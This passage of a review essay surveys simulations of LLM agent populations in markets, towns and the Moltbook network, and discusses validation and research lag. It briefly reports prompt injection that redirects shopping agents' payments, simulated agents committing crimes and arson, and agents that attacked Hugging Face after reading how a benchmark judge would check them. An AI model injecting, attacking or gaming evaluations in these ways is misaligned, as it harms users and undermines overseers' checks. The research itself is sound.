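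The modeller also has less control over why agents act, because a language model's rule has to be inferred from its behaviour, while a random trader's rule is written in the program. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all based on the same model. Values and costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and the equilibrium price was $2. Each market lasted five rounds, with ten runs per model. In the last round, efficiency was 91% with GPT-5.4 mini, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% with GPT-5.4. Efficiency with GPT-5.4 had fallen to 36% in the fourth round.

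The main cause was haggling, with most agents improving on the best offer by one cent at a time. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap this way takes about 200 offers, and a round had only 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost gone, so many rounds ended before they could trade. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have led to more trades, but point out that a slow market is itself less efficient.

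*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes from the zero-intelligence experiments that good market rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque objectives. But rules that work well with random traders can work badly with haggling agents that hold out for a better price, so a designer has to test the rules with the agents that will use them.

### Magentic Marketplace

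*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches a catalogue, writes to businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as live music. The customer's payoff is

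*V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. *V* is twice the average price of the items. If they cost 20 on average, a perfect match at 18 is worth 40 − 18 = 22 to the customer. The same meal without the live music is worth −18.

Bansal and colleagues measured welfare as the sum of these payoffs. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when the search tool returned the three best matches. When assistants had to write their own queries and page through the results, the leading commercial models did worse. They still beat a customer who knew nothing about the businesses' features and always bought from the cheapest one with the right items, so the agents' conversations conveyed useful information.

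When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that first proposals had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones, though the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold. This bias may help explain why more choice did harm, since an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. The bias also gives businesses a reason to invest in faster replies instead of lower prices, although a customer loses nothing by taking the first acceptable offer if later ones are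 no better.

In another test, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

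These models are now old, and the market was static. Neither side learned from earlier purchases, so the simulation could not show whether businesses would start competing on speed.

### A town run by 100 agents

Experiments can run longer when money keeps circulating. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) models the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 LLM agents who work, shop and in some cases own a business. Tourists bring in money from outside. The town updates every simulated hour, and agents act at different moments within the hour. The study used 21.5 billion tokens across 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

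Regmi and colleagues tested how demand spreads by comparing towns with few tourists to towns with twelve times as many.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
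| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

The rise in revenue almost exactly equals the tourists' extra spending, so it is less informative than it looks. Everyone else spent about 200,000 rupees in both kinds of town. More importantly, the extra money did not spread through the local economy. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90% to 20%, and businesses left almost all of their 3,981 prices unchanged.

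Owners could change prices, but in a typical run the agents did so about 18 times in 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the design made menu prices slow to change, but they did not measure how much this contributed to the small number of changes. They also did not test whether just reminding owners that they could raise wages would have led them to do so.

Agents also kept most of the money given directly to them. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still had 96.7% of it 13 days later. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although 13 days is a short time in which to spend one.

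The length of a run affected the conclusions. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth ranks was 0.964, so the ranking looked fixed. The correlation was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. Some decline is expected in a longer run, but if every fortnight had reshuffled wealth as much as the first, the correlation would have fallen further, to about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26. The reshuffling therefore seems to have slowed, although only four runs lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26.

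Regmi and colleagues then changed one component at a time and compared runs with the same seeds. Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed all eight outcomes they measured. For example, median wealth fell by 23% and failed economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome.

The model comparison was more sensitive than the memory test. It had nine pairs of runs, so its lowest possible p-value was 2/2⁹, or 0.004. All eight outcomes reached that value, which means that all nine pairs moved in the same direction on every outcome. The memory test had six pairs, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.031, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Swapping the model also meant changing technical settings, because gpt-oss-20b did not work with the original ones. Even so, the swap changed the outcomes much more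 than removing memory did.

### Scale, horizon and incentives

AIvilization, which opened to the public in August 2025, is far larger. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with tens of thousands of agents that study, work, produce goods and trade, while human users give them goals and instructions. Each good has a pool of units and coins that agents trade with, and a formula sets the price by keeping the number of units times the number of coins constant. In a pool of 100 fish and 1,000 coins, a fish costs about 10 coins. Buying ten fish costs 111 coins, because the pool then holds 90 fish and 1,111 coins, and 90 × 1,111 is about 100 × 1,000. The price rises to about 12.3 coins.

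*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) uses a much smaller world with higher stakes. Six agents start with 38 units of energy each and lose 3 units a day, plus a small amount for each call to the model. An agent that runs out can no longer take part. Each day there are three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and in most of the worlds an elected agent decides who may work on them.

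| System | Agents | Time covered | Runs | What agents can gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Up to 400 | One shopping task per customer | 5 per experiment | Value of a purchase minus its price |
| Pokhara town | 100 | 2 to 26 weeks | 91 | Wages, business income, savings |
| AIvilization | Tens of thousands | Months of public use | 1 public world | Wealth, education, jobs, physical condition |
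| Zhang and Shang's worlds | 6 | 25 days | 24 | Energy needed to continue |

A large simulated world can show patterns that a small one cannot, but a single public world has no control group. In AIvilization, the prices of all 23 goods had occasional extreme jumps and alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as prices in real markets do. Since the pricing formula turns every trade into a price change, bursts of trading would cause some turbulence even if the agents traded at random. Fan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.65 between education and wealth among employed agents, but they point out that they built this link in by requiring more education for better jobs.

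Researchers can easily rerun small simulated worlds with different incentives. When Zhang and Shang let agents continue after running out of energy, the number of transfers between agents fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds. Agents stopped rescuing one another because none needed rescuing, but they still competed in elections for control over the puzzles because work was still scarce.

### An economy's dynamics or one model's habits

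A habit peculiar to one language model is an error in a simulation of human society, but it belongs in a simulation of AI agents as long as the real agents use that model with similar prompts and tools. Most simulations use only one or two models, which makes it hard to know which results would hold for others.

In Zhang and Shang's experiment, the average across providers combines two different reactions. The two worlds with GPT agents account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, because DeepSeek agents made hardly any even when their survival depended on energy. When energy no longer mattered, only DeepSeek agents promised access to the puzzles more often.

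Chupilkin varied the model and the market rules but kept the values and costs from the example above. In a call market, everyone submits one sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the posted markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or declines. In bargaining, random pairs make one proposal each. The table shows efficiency for each combination of model and rules in ten markets of five periods.

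| Model | Call market | Sellers post prices | Buyers post prices | Continuous double auction | Bargaining in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3% | 68.2% | 68.0% | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 74.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 54.8% | 51.1% | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 68.2% | 59.8% | 35.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini was the best model in the call market and the worst in the double auction, so neither the model nor the rules alone explains the results. Some of the loss in bargaining comes from how the agents are paired. The gains from all 16 possible pairs add up to 405, and each pair meets a quarter of the time, so even honest agents would realise only 101 of the possible 120 on average, or 84%. Gemini's 81% was close to this limit. The other three models lost much more through their own offers.

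Another check is to replace the agents with ones that don't respond to anything. Itkin rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy in which LLM households decide how much to work and spend. Researchers often cite EconAgent for reproducing two patterns found in real economies, Okun's law (higher unemployment goes with lower output) and the Phillips curve (lower unemployment goes with higher inflation). Households that followed a fixed policy and responded to nothing also produced Okun's law, because it follows from the simulation's accounting. The Phillips curve did depend on how the agents behaved, and it appeared only when the LLM reasoned before answering.

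## Data, calibration and validation

Modellers check a simulation by comparing it with data. For populations of AI agents, most of that data is private and spread among several parties.

### What a model needs and who has it

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the best-documented live population. The table compares what a model needs with what outsiders could see of Moltbook by the end of 2026.

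| What the model needs | Who has it | Visible to outsiders on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents, by model and version | Developers, for models they host; often nobody, for models on private computers | Number of accounts, but not their models |
| Who acts for whom | The platform and the owners | Only owners who linked a public profile |
| Payoffs | Principals, who may never have written them down | Almost nothing |
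| Who interacts with whom | The platform | Posts, comments and vote totals |
| Rules as implemented | The platform | Archived instruction files, but not the software |
| Dates of updates | Developers, the platform and owners, each for their own part | Some changes to the instruction files |

Even the number of agents is uncertain. Moltbook claimed more than 2.8 million on its homepage, as shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that a security breach in January revealed about 1.5 million agents run from roughly 17,000 human accounts. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found only 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by mid-June. A model based on the homepage figure would include about 15 times as many agents as had posted or commented.

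The agents' instructions are harder to obtain. Owners choose the language model and describe the agent's personality, working rules and user in text files. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), these files stay on the owner's machine and Moltbook gives no access to them. Owners are also hard to identify. Of the 30,076 regularly active agents that Lai and colleagues studied, only 2,525 had both an identifiable owner and enough weeks of data.

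Researchers have collected large datasets of agents' writing. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) published a corpus of 1.3 million Moltbook posts and 6.7 million comments. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (2025) compares 65,000 agents on an older network, Chirper.ai, with 117,000 users of Mastodon, a network for people. A model of trading agents would also need data on their offers, refusals and payments, which these datasets do not contain.

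### How different mechanisms fit the same total

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. The main difficulty is that models with different mechanisms can match the same totals equally well.

Suppose 100 assistants use a rate-limited service, and the provider sees only that they send 2,000 requests an hour, or 20 each. Let each assistant send

*q* = *a* + *b* × (average requests per assistant),

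where *a* is what its user needs and *b* is how strongly it reacts to the load from everyone, for example by sending duplicate requests when the service is slow. If all the assistants are alike, *q* = *a*/(1 − *b*), so any *a* and *b* with *a* = 20(1 − *b*) fit the data perfectly. The provider now considers limiting half the assistants to 8 requests an hour.

| User's need (*a*) | Reaction to load (*b*) | Total before the limit | Total after the limit |
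|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2,000 | 909 |

In the second row, the average falls to 12 requests, so the unrestricted assistants send 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 each. If the service can handle 1,250 requests an hour, the limit prevents overload in this row but not in the first.

More hours of the same data would not help, because every row predicts 2,000 requests every hour. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. The provider needs data from a situation where the rows' predictions differ. It could limit ten assistants on a few randomly chosen days and watch the other 90. Those 90 would send 20 requests each if *b* = 0, 18.9 if *b* = 0.5 and 14.3 if *b* = 0.9.

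De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found that activity was about as unevenly distributed as in human online communities. Calibrating a model only to that distribution would therefore not distinguish AI agents from human users. The relationship between upvotes and discussion size differed from the human pattern, so it is a more informative calibration target.

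### Grades of validation

Validation tests a model against evidence not used to build or calibrate it. The easiest test to pass is whether the simulated behaviour looks plausible. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers in which interacting LLM agents represented people. Subjective checks were the main form of validation in 22 of the papers and the only form in 15. The judges were sometimes the researchers and sometimes other language models. A judge can catch absurd behaviour, but people are poor at recognising AI-written text. Closer comparisons found that LLM conversations were longer and more polite than human ones.

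A somewhat harder test is whether the simulation reproduces known patterns. Fan and colleagues used this test on prices in AIvilization. Passing it proves little if the pattern follows from the simulation's own rules, as Okun's law does in EconAgent. A language model may also be repeating a pattern described in its training data, a problem that the 2026 version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, calls data leakage.

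Predicting held-out data, which the modeller sets aside during calibration, is a more demanding test. One study in the review gave shopping agents part of real customers' purchase histories and checked whether the agents bought the remaining items. For a population of agents, the held-out data should come from a later period, because agents active in the same week react to the same events. But all three rows in the table above would pass even this test as long as the service stayed the same.

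The hardest test of a model is to predict what happens when someone changes the rules. Moltbook allows some tests of this kind, because Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived instruction files to date six changes. On 8 February, for example, the platform limited agents in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. A modeller could calibrate on the data up to 7 February and check whether the model predicts this drop.

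The limits may not explain the fall in new agents' activity. Posts per new agent barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6, and stayed above the stated limit of three. Other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the 20 comments allowed. Comments across the whole platform also fell that week, from a peak of 2.2 million a day to under 10,000. Comparing new agents with agents just over a day old, which were exempt, would help separate the effect of the limits from the general decline.

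Validation also has to test the behaviour that matters for the model's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers often simulate social media to test a recommendation algorithm, but validate the style of the agents' posts. Unless the algorithm depends on style, it is more important to validate who reacts to whom and when.

### Imitating people and modelling AI agents

In one experimental game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra points. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. The models therefore imitated people poorly, but if they were playing the game on behalf of real principals,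 19 or 20 would be the correct prediction of their choices.

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should study societies of agents in their own right rather than as simulations of human society. This makes one part of validation easier, because the modeller can run the same language model that principals use. However, the deployed agent also has a prompt, tools and something at stake.

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) placed 13 agents on Moltbook for a week to measure the effect of some of these differences. Four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their personality file. Their messages averaged 9, 84, 122 and 261 words. Four others shared the default files but ran on different models, and their messages averaged between 96 and 216 words. Each condition had only one agent, so some of the differences may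 be due to chance, and the tersest agent's file included an instruction to speak rarely. The experiment is still good evidence that an agent's model alone is not enough to predict its behaviour.

The prisoner's dilemma experiments showed that rescaling the penalties alone can change how often LLM agents cooperate, so results with play money may not carry over to real purchases. Swapping the language model also changed every outcome measured in the simulated town of Pokhara, so an ecosystem model validated against one set of agents has to be tested again when developers replace them.

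### The dispute over generative simulation

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the old problems of agent-based simulation worse. Researchers cannot fully trace why a model gives a particular answer, the answer can change from run to run, and each run is expensive. According to Larooij and Törnberg's review of 35 papers, most relied on a single run and none did enough sensitivity analysis, which means systematically changing the assumptions to see which ones affect the results.

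Conventional simulations can avoid this criticism by being carefully calibrated to a real case, or by being so simple that the simulation itself is an explanation, like Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that LLM simulations can do either, because they are hard to calibrate and too complicated to explain much.

Anthis and colleagues defend the method and consider its problems solvable. They accept that language models vary too little, misrepresent some groups, tend to give answers that please the user, produce human-like answers through non-human processes and may fail in unfamiliar settings. In the largest test they cite, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments on representative US samples, after adjustment for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built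 an agent from each interview. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for pilot studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than following a false lead.

The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. Larooij and Törnberg excluded simulated surveys and reviewed only simulations in which agents influence one another. The successes that Anthis and colleagues highlight come from predicting how people respond to surveys and experiments. A model that predicts individual answers accurately may still misrepresent a population, because interaction can amplify small errors. One simulation in Larooij and Törnberg's review reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, where an early like or dislike influences later votes, but the effect was stronger among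 agents than among people.

The 91% figure is therefore a good reason to use language models when deciding which experiments to run on people, but it is little evidence that a simulated marketplace is accurate. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position and would limit simulations to questions where researchers can show that the method is valid. Methods for showing this are still immature, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

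### Whose behaviour Moltbook records

A live platform avoids some of these problems, but its data mix the behaviour of agents with that of their owners. In early 2026, Moltbook agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the platform as one where no humans take part in the interactions, but the January breach had exposed a way for people to post as any agent.

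Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at set intervals to check the platform, so regular gaps between posts suggest that an agent is following its schedule. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average, and classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. The remaining agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

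These percentages are not reliable estimates of how many agents acted on their own. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the ratio is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. An agent that posts half the time has a ratio of 0.71 and falls in the middle category, even if nobody intervenes.

The platform also changed its schedule during Li's two-week study. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, it cut the recommended check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check-in for four days before the change and four days after it would have a ratio of about 1.24 over the whole period, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed the schedule exactly.

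Li's main check used the shutdown after the breach. The paper says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but its timestamps are about 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention but doesn't show that they wrote the posts. Li acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test the method.

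The study is more convincing about particular events. Four accounts with coordinated timing wrote 32% of the early comments. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent, which is a good reason not to cite them as spontaneous behaviour of an AI population.

The platform is a third influence. Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist and carry it out. After a redesign in March added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute behaviour that changed with the instructions to the platform, and behaviour that persisted, such as a flattering tone, to the language models. But persistent behaviour could also come from owners' files or from instructions that never changed. For example, 63% of posts were in the "general" community, which every posting example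 in the instructions used.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents kept producing varied posts tended to value novelty, supply wide-ranging material and revise it when the posts became repetitive. How often they intervened did not by itself distinguish them from other owners. The sample includes only owners whom the researchers could identify and who agreed to take part, but the findings show a limit of any method based on timing, because a file that an owner writes once can shape everything an agent posts for months without changing when it posts.

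### Simulated survival

If live data cannot separate these influences, a modeller can put agents in a world where every instruction is known. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated town that had live weather and news, more than 120 tools and democratic self-government. Every run had the same roles and starting conditions. Fortune (2026) reported five 15-day runs, four with a single model family and one with a mixture. The crime figures in the table also come from Fortune, and the survival figures come from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

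| Agents based on | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude | Largely stable democracy with no crime |
| Gemini | All ten agents survived, with conflict and destruction of property towards the end |
| GPT-5-mini | All ten agents lost, with little violence |
| Grok | All ten agents lost within four days, after 183 crimes |
| A mixture | Three agents survived |

One run per condition can show what can happen but not how often. The ten agents in a town are not ten independent tests, because each agent's behaviour affects the others.

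The cause of the crimes is also unclear. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reported the researchers' explanation that the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This fits poorly with the worst case, which ended within four days. The towns' rules are another possible cause. Each town had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that reports had no effect and no crime was punished. Claude's town had no crime under the same rules, so a lack of enforcement alone does not explain the differences. No run included punishment, so it is unknown whether it would have saved Grok's town.

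The finding most likely to transfer to real deployments is that populations with the same roles and rules can behave very differently when they run on different models. The crime rates are much less likely to transfer, because a real agent usually works for a principal who can correct it or switch it off, and a victim may have contracts or courts to turn to. *Guardrails Between Agents* adds that one party ran all the town's agents and the software that applied the town's rules, whereas a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have no such party that they both trust.

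Akkil and colleagues released their prompts, logs and configurations, so others can repeat the runs and add punishments as long as the same model versions remain available. Until someone does, modellers should keep the results out of estimates of real-world risk. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, so anyone who counts the monitor's entries to estimate how often agents commit crimes would include simulated arson.

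## Why modelling trails deployment

Modelling trails deployment when many people rely on a kind of agent before anyone has tested a model of how those agents behave together. The definition requires a tested model because theory can exist long before the agents it applies to. Researchers can measure the lag by how old a study's language models are when the study appears, how long after an incident the first formal model of it appears, or how much the agent populations they study differ from those in use.

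### The age of the models tested

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. In the median publication, the newest model tested had been available for 474 days. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) applies a similar measure to medicine.

| Type of publication | Median age of the newest model tested |
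|---|---|
| Medical preprints (papers posted before peer review) | 3 months |
| Preprints from 2026 in Gabashvili's sample | 7.5 months |
| Journal articles from 2026 in Gabashvili's sample | 19 months |
| Medical randomised trials | 21 months |

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay in journals. Where Gabashvili could find submission dates, the median model was already 299 days old when the journal received the paper, and publication took another 137 days.

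Age is a crude measure, because a new model can be weaker than an older one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a capability index to compare the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about four points a year. But most papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. In the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

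Neither sample focuses on interacting agents, so both give only a rough idea of the lag in research on agent populations.

### From an incident to its first model

The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July 2026. The data became public 46 days later, on 26 August, when METR published its timeline of the agents. Graber's model is dated 2 October, 83 days after the peak. A single case cannot show what delay is typical.

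### Populations studied and populations in use

Zúñiga Bolívar notes in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that earlier evolutionary studies of LLM agents used either older models or a single type of dilemma. The table shows what four papers from 2026 studied.

| Study | Interacting agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Groups of 4 or 64, from 512 simulated users | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
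| Zúñiga Bolívar | Pairs, from 12 agents | Four models from three companies |
| Bichler and colleagues | Two sellers | Gemini 3 Flash and others |
| Graber | 1,206 agents in a real incident | Models in an internal OpenAI evaluation |

Larger simulations exist, including one with 10,000 agents. But Lee and colleagues point out that its agents had cooperative objectives, while simulations of agents with competing objectives tend to be small. Large populations with competing objectives matter most for personal assistants, which companies released very quickly in late 2026.

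Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent on 8 September. It books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week. That is almost 6,000 times as many users as Willis and colleagues simulated.

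OpenAI launched a similar product, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

With the typical delay for 2026, a preprint testing a language model released on the day Muse launched would appear in late April 2027, and a journal article in late March 2028. The user numbers show how fast agents can be deployed, but not how often these agents interact or compete for the same resources.

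### Proposed causes of the lag

Much of the necessary data is private. For example, METR's timeline records when each agent joined the message board and when it attacked, but not which agents received assignments from a coordinator. Graber therefore could not test whether agents with assignments attacked earlier than agents without them that had joined at the same time and had as much running time left. METR or OpenAI would have to supply the assignment records. Companies may also hold records of many other incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which are not known to have caused harm.

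Frequent model releases change the population of agents while researchers study it. In 2023, 69% of the publications in Gabashvili's sample appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model they tested. By 2026 the share was 97%, even though the median age of the models had fallen slightly since 2025. Dots changed within weeks of their launch. In November, OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, its top model when Dots launched, and released two newer models the same month.

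Some earlier results still hold after a new model is released. For instance, the finding that GPT-4 sellers keep prices high also held for GPT-5.2. The most capable model also isn't always the right one to study, because a population of agents that runs mostly on cheap models may behave differently from one that runs on the best.

Another proposed cause is that developers evaluate agents one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the risk classification by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, warned that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation although they would soon interact. Later that year, an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, added that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents behave together. Academic researchers have since run models from several vendors together, but usually without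 the tools, memory and accounts that the commercial products have.

Testing one agent can miss effects that appear only when many people use agents. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can notice that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop matches lower prices, and request a refund once the user approves. One agent doing this helps its user and costs the shop little. But if 1,000 people recently bought the television, a $300 price cut costs the shop $15,000 in refunds if 5% of them claim, and $300,000 if every buyer has an agent that claims. The shop might respond by cutting prices less often or by no longer matching them.

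Large experiments are also expensive. Willis and colleagues set their models to low reasoning effort to control costs. Bichler and colleagues say that testing every combination of models, prompts and deployment choices is infeasible. Suppose a researcher wants to compare AI sellers using five models, four prompts, three kinds of memory and two levels of price information. That makes 120 kinds of seller and 7,260 possible pairs, including pairs of the same kind. With ten runs of 300 rounds for each pair, the sellers would make about 44 million decisions.

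Falling prices help only to a limited extent. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. At a seventh of the cost per decision, the same budget would cover only about 2.6 times as many kinds of seller, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of kinds.

The evidence about commercial rewards is less direct. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps. This is a strong reason to release agents, whereas a study of how they affect shops or other people's assistants mostly benefits people who don't pay for it. Companies do support some of this research, and one of the four researchers on the study by Willis and colleagues works at Google DeepMind. None of this measures how much more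 research there would be if it were more profitable.

### The Lucas critique

Even an up-to-date model can fail once someone bases a policy on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about models used to set economic policy. These models relied on patterns in people's past behaviour, but those patterns depended partly on the old policy, so a new policy could change them.

Suppose 100 assistants each send 20 requests an hour to a service, which is exactly what their users need. The provider then has to cut the number it serves from 2,000 an hour to 1,000, and it divides the 1,000 in proportion to how many requests each assistant sends. Based on past behaviour, the provider's model predicts that each assistant will send 20 and have 10 served. But an assistant that sends 40 while the others still send 20 will have 19.8 served. If all of them send 40, each is back to 10, and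 the provider can no longer tell from the number of requests what users need. The past data were accurate, but they were collected before the new rule gave assistants a reason to send more requests than their users need.

Lucas's remedy was to model the goals and constraints that stay the same when a policy changes. In the example, a model that gives each assistant the goal of getting 20 requests served would predict the exaggeration. The remedy is harder to apply to LLM agents, because their behaviour may not follow any stable payoff and can change suddenly after a prompt or model update.

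AI agents can also respond to a published description of a rule that is not in force. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had read the paper describing their evaluation benchmark. The paper said that a judge would check both whether an answer was correct and whether the agent had found it in the intended way. The agents attacked largely to deal with this second check, but OpenAI's internal version of the benchmark did not include it. A model based only on the software that was running would have left out their main reason to attack.

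The critique implies that part of the lag is unavoidable, because nobody can observe how agents respond to a rule until some of them face it. But a small trial can provide that evidence before the rule applies to everyone.

### Theory and safeguards that came first

Some theory was ready well before deployment. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report described selection pressures, network effects and collusion more than 18 months before Muse, though it acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Developers can learn from such work what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how likely or how large these effects will be among the agents people use.

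Modelling can be fast once data are available. Graber's work accounted for at most 37 days of the 83-day delay after the July attack, counting from the publication of METR's timeline.

Some safeguards don't need a full model. A circuit breaker pauses activity when a measured quantity passes a limit, whatever caused the rise. According to SIPRI, AI companies already use circuit breakers that call in a human when an agent crosses certain thresholds. For example, a service that averages 2,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 200, could pause new requests at 2,600. If hourly demand follows a normal distribution, this limit would interrupt ordinary traffic only about once a month.

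A circuit breaker needs a measurement that reveals the problem in time. In the July attack, the alert came a week after activity on the message board had wound down. Agents that learn about the limit may also rush to send their requests before the pause, another example of the Lucas critique.

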